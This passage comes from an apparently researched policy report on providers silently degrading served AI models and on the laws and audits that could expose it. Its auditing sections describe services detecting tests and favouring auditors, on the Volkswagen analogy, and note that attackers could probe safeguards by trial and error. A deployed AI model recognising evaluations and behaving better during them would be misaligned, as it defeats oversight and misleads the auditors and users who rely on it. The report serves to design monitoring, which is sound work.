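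Neither law defines "substantially modified". Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a change qualifies. A company that counts only gains in capability could publish no report on quantized copies, new routers or lower effort settings. Even if it published a report, customers might not learn what had changed. New York's list of report contents includes the release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but not precision or reasoning effort.

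A company's own framework may constrain it more than the reporting rule does. Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general will be able to seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its framework. If the framework promised a classifier on biology questions and the company removed it to save compute, the company would be in breach whether or not the model counted as modified. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the Act's earlier version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Customers can't sue under the Act.

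### What European consumers can demand

The most direct rule on changes to a running service is Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive. If a trader changes a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it up to the contract, four conditions apply:

- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
- The consumer must not pay extra.
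- The trader must tell the consumer clearly about the change.
- If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the trader must also explain the change reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email.

In the last case, the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the trader lets consumers keep the old version at no extra cost, but the trader must still give advance notice and mention that option in it.

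This rule covers all three kinds of downgrade because it depends on the effect on the consumer, not the technique. But a valid reason is not hard to find. Under the Directive's recitals, adapting a service to more users counts as one, which would cover a provider short of computing power.

The European Union meant the Directive to cover software as a service, including some services provided in exchange for personal data instead of money. But it protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it usually doesn't protect a programmer who uses a coding tool at work, unless national law extends the protection to small businesses.

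Under European Union law, a contract term that reduces these rights does not bind the consumer if the consumer agreed to it before the trader gave notice of the change.

The Directive covers accidental faults in a different part from modifications the trader chooses to make. If a compiler bug leaves the service worse than the contract promises, the consumer can demand a repair, a price reduction or, if the fault is more than minor, cancellation. For a continuous service, the trader has the burden of proving that the service met the contract at the time. The consumer therefore doesn't have to send the hundreds of test requests that an outside audit needs, although someone still has to notice the fault.

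### Apple's slower iPhones

The closest precedent is Apple's slowing of older iPhones. In January 2017, Apple released an update that reduced peak speed on iPhones with worn batteries, because those phones had been shutting down unexpectedly. That December, John Poole, whose company makes the Geekbench speed test, published the distribution of Geekbench scores for different versions of the iPhone software. Phones of the same model had begun to cluster at several lower speeds. Apple confirmed the slowdown two days later, then apologised and cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29.

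Apple had a respectable reason, since a slow phone is better than one that switches itself off. The authorities mainly objected to its silence:

- Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018. Half was for pressing owners to install updates without warning them about the effects, and half was for giving too little information about batteries.
- Britain's competition authority accepted a promise in 2019 that Apple would tell owners clearly if a future update materially changed how the phone managed its performance.
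- France's consumer authority announced a €25 million settlement in 2020 for a misleading omission. Owners did not know that the updates could slow their phones, and they could not go back to the earlier software.
- More than 30 US states settled for $113 million in 2020. Apple denied wrongdoing, but agreed to give truthful information about battery health and performance. It separately agreed to pay owners between $310 million and $500 million.

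By analogy, overloaded servers do not excuse a provider from disclosing that it has cut a model's reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because Apple changed a device people had already bought, and some of them replaced their phones as a result, while an AI subscriber can leave at the end of the month. An iPhone's speed is also much easier to measure than a model's judgment.

The fines were small and came late. France acted three years after the first update, and its €25 million fine equaled a little under an hour of Apple's 2019 revenue, which was about $260 billion. Apple paid American owners far more.

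The EU has since passed a law against conduct similar to that in the Apple case. Directive 2024/825, due to apply from September 27, 2026, bans traders from withholding the fact that a software update will harm the use of a digital service. Courts have not yet decided whether the ban covers a setting that a provider changes on its own servers, without the user installing anything.

### Deception in the United States

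Federal law has no equivalent of Article 19. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. Its 1983 policy statement calls a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

A host that advertises 16-bit weights but serves 4-bit ones is making a false claim, and so is a service that displays one model's name while its router uses another. A deception case is harder to make if the host advertises only the model's name, because the FTC would have to show that customers reasonably took the name to mean the version the developer released. Challenging a lower effort setting is harder still if nobody told customers how much reasoning they would get.

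Public reassurances can therefore create legal risk. Anthropic has said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and a statement like that could lead to a deception claim if it turned out to be false. A company that promises nothing faces less of this risk. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but state attorneys general and customers can often seek money under state laws, as they did with Apple.

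### What the contracts promise

Providers are most specific about when they will retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. The page that sets out these periods lists three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were once OpenAI's main general models. Customers' software can read a model's shutdown date. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice in its 2025 documentation.

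Providers make looser promises about models still in service. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* says snapshots let developers lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, but it lists only the undated name `gpt-5.6-sol`. Models have sometimes changed under the same name. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on February 10, 2026. In 2025, Google's documentation said that stable Gemini versions usually don't change, and promised two weeks' notice by email before a "latest" alias moved to a new version.

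Anthropic's promise not to update a fixed snapshot's weights or configuration is the most useful of these for detecting cost-cutting changes. Serving a 4-bit copy would arguably break the promise, because rounding changes the weights. Storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits would not change the weights, so whether it broke the promise would depend on what "configuration" means. The promise does not cover the router, safety classifiers or sampling logic.

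These promises cover model versions, but a customer may care more about results. A mid-2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement came closer to covering results. If an update materially reduced the services' functionality, OpenAI would email the customer, who then had five business days to decide whether to terminate with 30 days' notice. Five days is very little time to run a proper evaluation, and a court might not treat somewhat worse answers as reduced "functionality". OpenAI (2025) issued a new agreement for businesses and developers, effective January 1, 2026, so customers need to check whether their own contract has such a clause.

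Providers announce many changes that they have no clear duty to disclose. For example, on October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced in its changelog that its Agents API would condense long conversations in the background by default. It told developers how to switch this off and said the feature might use more tokens.

### Half the reasoning overnight

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code serves a frontier model through a subscription app and an API. In December 2026, it halves the default reasoning effort in both without announcing the change. The weights, names and prices stay the same, and users can turn the setting back up.

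| Rule | Who must be told |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, if the cut materially undermines the case for the model's safety |
| EU Digital Content Directive | Consumers in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The public, if the cut makes this a "substantially modified" model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody until January 1, 2027, then as in California |
| US deception law | Customers, if silence would make the company's claims misleading |
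| Business contracts | Whoever the contract names, if it covers defaults or reduced functionality |

Only the European consumer rule clearly requires the company to tell its users. Whether it must tell them in advance and let them cancel is less clear, because both duties depend on whether the harm is more than minor. A court could find the 3% drop reported in the Claude Code dispute minor and the 47% drop more than minor. The company could also point out that anyone can restore the old setting. If this brings back the old service at no extra cost, consumers lose the right to cancel, but any duty to give advance notice remains.

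Under the Code, whether a developer has reason to update its Model Report depends largely on which tests it runs. Fu and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that halving the reasoning could make a model clearly less safe on requests with a hidden purpose. A similar drop on weapons questions would be a strong reason to update the report, but a developer that tested only openly harmful requests might see no reason to do so. The Code notes that computing power at the time of use can affect how well safeguards work, but it doesn't specify how large a cut must be to count as material.

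In California, the company would probably publish nothing, because the weights are the same and its own framework determines what counts as a substantial modification. API customers whose software sets the effort explicitly would be unaffected. Those who rely on the default would have to argue that it is part of the "configuration" or "functionality" they were promised.

One of those customers might be a small company that sells a homework tutor to families in Germany. The company must provide those families with the service their contract promises, even though nobody has told it that the model behind the tutor now reasons half as much. If the tutor gets noticeably worse, the families can claim against the company, which then has to seek compensation from its supplier under national law.

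## Which monitoring and disclosure rules would work?

The company that sells the homework tutor can't retest its product until it learns that the model has changed. A good rule would require providers to send a model identifier with every answer, change that identifier whenever they change the served model, and publish a dated explanation of each significant change. Independent testers would check these disclosures through ordinary accounts, and a regulator would penalise false ones.

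Such a rule has to meet five conditions:

- Someone other than the provider can observe the change.
- An outsider can check what the provider reports.
- The provider cannot easily recognise the check and behave better during it.
- Somebody with the power to respond does so.
- The cost is proportionate to the harm.

Other industries have tried similar rules, with mixed results.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

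Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows in January 1998, after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not depended on the score before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. A companion study, *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations in Los Angeles*, put the fall at 13.1%.

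The hospital result mattered most because grades might also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County* reports that when a county official said in 1998 that the grades had made food safer, his only evidence was that they were going up.

Jin and Leslie's estimate depends on a comparison with the rest of California. If illness fell by 30% in Los Angeles and by 10% elsewhere, for example, the 20-point difference would be attributed to grading. That is correct only if both places would have followed the same trend without grading, and they probably would not have. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California in the preceding years, and that illness then dropped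 sharply across the region. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same estimated effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so grades may well have changed how restaurants and customers behaved without reducing illness.

Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading, and a misleading finding that grading reduced illness came up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. A published refusal score for AI models could also mislead regulators, because a provider can raise it by training on the test questions. Any published score should therefore come from questions the provider has not seen.

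### Measuring broadband in people's homes

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has published measurements of home internet speeds since 2011. Volunteers connect a small device to their router, and it runs tests when nobody is using the connection heavily. The FCC's *Technical Appendix to the Thirteenth MBA Report* explains that people who test their connection by hand might do so only when something seems wrong, which would bias the results. Complaints about AI models have the same bias.

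In 2011, DSL services, which run over telephone lines, delivered 82% of their advertised speed at peak times, and cable services delivered 93%, according to Speed Matters' *FCC Takes America's Broadband Pulse*. By autumn 2022, eight of the 12 services tested delivered at least their advertised speed, and the other four delivered 86% to 90% of it, according to the FCC's *Thirteenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report*. Networks also improved in those years, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to the measurements.

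The FCC also reports the share of the advertised speed that at least 80% of subscribers get at least 80% of the time. By that stricter measure, only six of the 12 services delivered what they advertised. AI users need a similar figure, because an average over all requests would not have shown how often Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected the same users.

The programme's main weakness was that internet providers knew who the volunteers were, because the FCC asked them to confirm each volunteer's speed plan. The providers signed a code of conduct against gaming the tests and did not learn which device belonged to whom. Even so, according to TechNewsWorld, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that companies had given tested households priority and persuaded the FCC to leave out unfavourable data. Salon's *Major ISPs colluded with FCC to lie about their internet speeds* (2019) names AT&T,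 Cox and Comcast among the companies that pressed for data to be removed. AT&T, which denied manipulating the results, is not among the ten providers in the FCC's 2023 report.

The FCC argues that a provider can hardly improve service for hundreds of scattered volunteers without improving it for everyone. AI providers do not face that difficulty, because they can treat each account differently.

### Cars that recognised the test

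Volkswagen automated this kind of cheating. Its diesel cars detected a laboratory emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and ran their pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

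Detection alone did not end the cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that achieved little. It admitted cheating in September 2015, more than a year after the road results, when US regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models. In 2016, it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims over its 2-litre cars.

An AI auditor could copy the road test by sending the same ordinary-looking questions through a known audit account and through accounts opened under other names. If the provider favoured the auditor, the two sets of answers would differ. This comparison needs no reference model, so it would work on closed models too. But the answers might also differ because the provider was running an experiment on some users, so the auditor would need the power to ask for an explanation.

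### Shrunken packages and pre-approved changes

Since July 2024, French supermarkets larger than 400 square metres have had to post a notice beside any product whose package has shrunk while its price per kilo or litre has risen. The notice gives the old and new quantities and the increase in unit price, and it must stay up for two months. Shoppers see it when they are deciding what to buy, and an inspector can check it with a scale.

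The French rule does not cover quality, so a biscuit maker can replace butter with palm oil without triggering a notice if the weight stays the same. An AI rule that covered only message limits and prices would have the same gap. An AI rule should require a notice whenever the provider changes one of a list of settings, such as precision or default effort. If it required a notice only when quality fell, the provider could avoid giving one by not measuring quality.

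US medical regulation offers a way to handle frequent changes. The maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will carry out and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Updates that follow the plan don't need a new application, but significant changes outside it generally do.

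An AI provider could use such a plan when reducing a model's numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits. The plan would name the safety tests and set the largest acceptable drop in refusals before anyone saw the results. But the Food and Drug Administration has specialists who review each plan, and it can keep a device off the market. A plan that an AI provider wrote and approved itself would be much weaker.

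### A log of changes

Most proposals for AI start with a public change log. Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change to models and infrastructure, however small, so that users can check whether their applications still work. In *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, tairc argues that a ban on changes would leave known weaknesses unfixed, and that the important distinction is between documented and untraceable changes.

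The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the FTC to require disclosure of each model's version, release date and "an overview of past edits". Some of this information would appear in machine-readable form on a central website. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and AI companies have asked for one federal transparency standard instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*.

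The bill doesn't specify whether a quantized copy or a lower effort setting counts as an edit, so the FTC would have to decide. It also exempts "fully open-source" models without defining them. If the exemption covered all open-weight models, it would leave out the hosts that most need monitoring, because most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected involved open-weight models.

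Anthropic has proposed transparency requirements under which companies would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that they had implemented it. That confirmation would not cover a change made to the model three months later to cut costs.

A log also depends on the provider knowing about the change and describing it accurately. Anthropic did not know about its 2025 faults when they began, and its changelog entry on Claude Code's lower effort setting left out several groups of customers.

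### An identifier on every answer

*The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), an article published by the cloud host DigitalOcean, acknowledges that platforms change weights, quantization and hardware without changing an endpoint's name. According to the summary on daily.dev, platforms should provide version strings that cover the whole system, machine-readable change logs, and regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

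In November 2023, OpenAI added a `system_fingerprint` field to its API to indicate changes in the system behind a model. But a single opaque code doesn't tell customers what changed, and it may change too often to be useful. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, 2025), so if it used similar codes, one fixed snapshot could have three at once.

Recording the weights, precision, system prompt, router, default effort and software in separate fields would solve much of this problem. A hospital could rerun its safety tests when the precision field changed and skip them when only the chip was new. The serving software should fill in the fields automatically from what it has loaded, because engineers can't record a fault they don't know about.

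A detailed identifier would also give auditors a specification to use in tests like those of Karvonen and colleagues. Without that specification, auditors first have to guess what the provider meant to run.

The table shows how four rules would probably have dealt with known silent changes.

| Silent change | Change log | Automatic identifier | Tracking through ordinary accounts | Retest before release |
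|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | No, it was an accident | Yes, if it covered server settings | Unlikely at 0.8% of requests, likelier at 16% | No |
| Claude compiler bug, 2025 | No | Would show new software, not the fault | Possibly, with many answers | Only with more sensitive tests |
| Lower effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Yes, but the real entry was incomplete | Yes | Only inside the app | Anthropic tested it and released it |
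| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | The planned change, not the bug | Yes, if it covered the app's code | Only in sessions left idle for an hour | No, it passed the tests |
| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, 2026 | No, they were there at launch | No, for the same reason | Only with questions about AI development | No |
| Llama hosts that differed from Meta's weights, 2024 | Only if the host admitted it | Yes, if truthful | Yes | Only if the host tested refusals |
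| Mistral model replaced at Together AI, 2026 | Yes, and Together AI announced it | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Rules that apply only to changes in a deployed model would not cover the Fable 5 case, because the restriction was there from the first day. Covering it would require developers to describe their safeguards clearly at release and to label each answer that a safeguard has weakened.

### Checks and penalties

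Without independent evidence, even a truthful explanation may not convince users. In April 2026, Anthropic denied that limits on computing power had led it to lower Claude Code's default effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A week later, the company published its detailed account of the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that one user welcomed the account but did not trust that all the problems had been fixed.

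Public tracking would give both sides better evidence. Chauvin is preparing a website with live results and asks providers to return log probabilities, at least for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where copying is less of a concern. That would leave the most advanced closed models the hardest to track. Trackers need protection, because a provider could close their accounts for automated testing. They also have to test apps as well as APIs, or they will miss changes like those in Claude Code.

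For closed models, the provider could attest to an auditor, who would confirm that the identifier matched the settings in use. The public would see only the result, but an outsider would have checked the condition that the table marks "if truthful".

Pinned versions prevent changes instead of revealing them. They would have protected Together AI's customers if the company had kept the old Mistral model available, but they don't prevent changes to a system prompt or effort setting that isn't pinned. Providers also retire old versions. Microsoft Azure gives 90 to 120 days' formal notice, according to tianpan.co's *AI Model APIs Are Software Dependencies You Can't See, Pin, or Track* (2026), which describes this as workable for customers who see the announcement. Keeping every version for years would be expensive, because a large model occupies many accelerators even if hardly anyone uses it.

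Retesting suits planned changes, but it works only if the tests are good and the provider acts on the results. Anthropic went ahead with its effort cut despite slightly worse test results. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to use trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. These commitments are useful, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps them. A rule could require the company to publish the test results with the new identifier.

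The other rules depend on liability for false claims. A host can stay silent about precision today, but a rule requiring a precision field with every answer would force it to either report the precision truthfully or make a false claim. Under the House bill, violating the FTC's disclosure rules would count as violating a trade regulation, so the agency could seek a fine even for a first knowing violation.

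Penalties could also make companies less candid. Anthropic's two detailed accounts gave its critics much of their evidence, and a company that expected a fine for every admitted fault would publish less. Fines should therefore apply to false statements and to known faults that a company fails to disclose, but not to honest mistakes that it reports promptly.

### Secrets and safeguards

Providers can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A dated record of every change might show when a company was short of computing power or preparing a release, although a statement that a model now runs at 8 bits gives a competitor little to copy. The House bill lets companies redact details to protect security or comply with federal law, provided they identify and justify each redaction, but it has no exception for commercial secrets. Giving the details to an auditor bound to confidentiality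 would reduce the risk of exposing them, though customers would then have to trust the auditor's judgment of what mattered.

Disclosure rules are harder to design for safeguards because visible safeguards are easier to probe, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. A provider could leave the safety classifier's version out of the public identifier, report it to an auditor, and announce the change publicly later.

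That solution doesn't help a user who has just received a deliberately weakened answer and needs to know immediately. A notice could leave out which words triggered the safeguard, but a patient attacker could still work out some of them by trial and error.

### Notices nobody reads

Most people will ignore most notices. Consumer Reports found that only 30% of shoppers recalled seeing the labels that US internet providers must display, according to Broadband Breakfast. A 2010 FCC survey found that 80% of broadband customers didn't know what speed they had bought. Most Claude Code users kept the lower effort setting despite the dialog about it.

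Machine-readable notices can work even if few people read them. A company's software could compare identifiers and start a test automatically, and a few trackers and journalists could warn everyone else. This works less well for individual chatbot users. The app should show them a short message when a change affects their plan, with a button to restore the old setting where possible. Routine changes, such as a new kernel, should appear only in the identifier and the log, because people would soon stop reading the messages if they got one for every change.

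### Urgent fixes and small hosts

Security fixes should be exempt from any waiting period for model changes, because delaying them would leave users exposed. The provider can update the model's identifier as soon as the fix goes live, explain the change a few days later, and publish technical details once attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. Some providers might call ordinary cost cuts urgent to avoid the wait, so the log should mark each use of the exemption, and an auditor should review a sample.

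Small hosts have a stronger complaint, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers. The venture capital firm a16z argues in *AI Model Facts* for lighter disclosure that small companies can manage. The House bill offers small businesses templates, expert help and three months without penalties. Its coverage depends partly on a model's size and reach, such as whether the model has more than 10 million monthly users.

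Computing a hash and reporting the precision cost a host very little, so even small hosts should do both. Safety tests cost more. Suppose a host offers 100 models, changes each one monthly and tests every new version on 2,300 answers of 1,000 tokens. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, generating the answers would cost about $5,500 a year. Grading them and investigating failures would cost extra, and the staff time could be a larger burden than the cost of generating the answers.

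Hosts could share that burden by publishing test results for each quantized file, so that others using the same file don't have to repeat the tests. But given Moonshot's trouble with vLLM, a host that relies on another's results would be wise to use the same software and prompt format, and to run a short test of its own.
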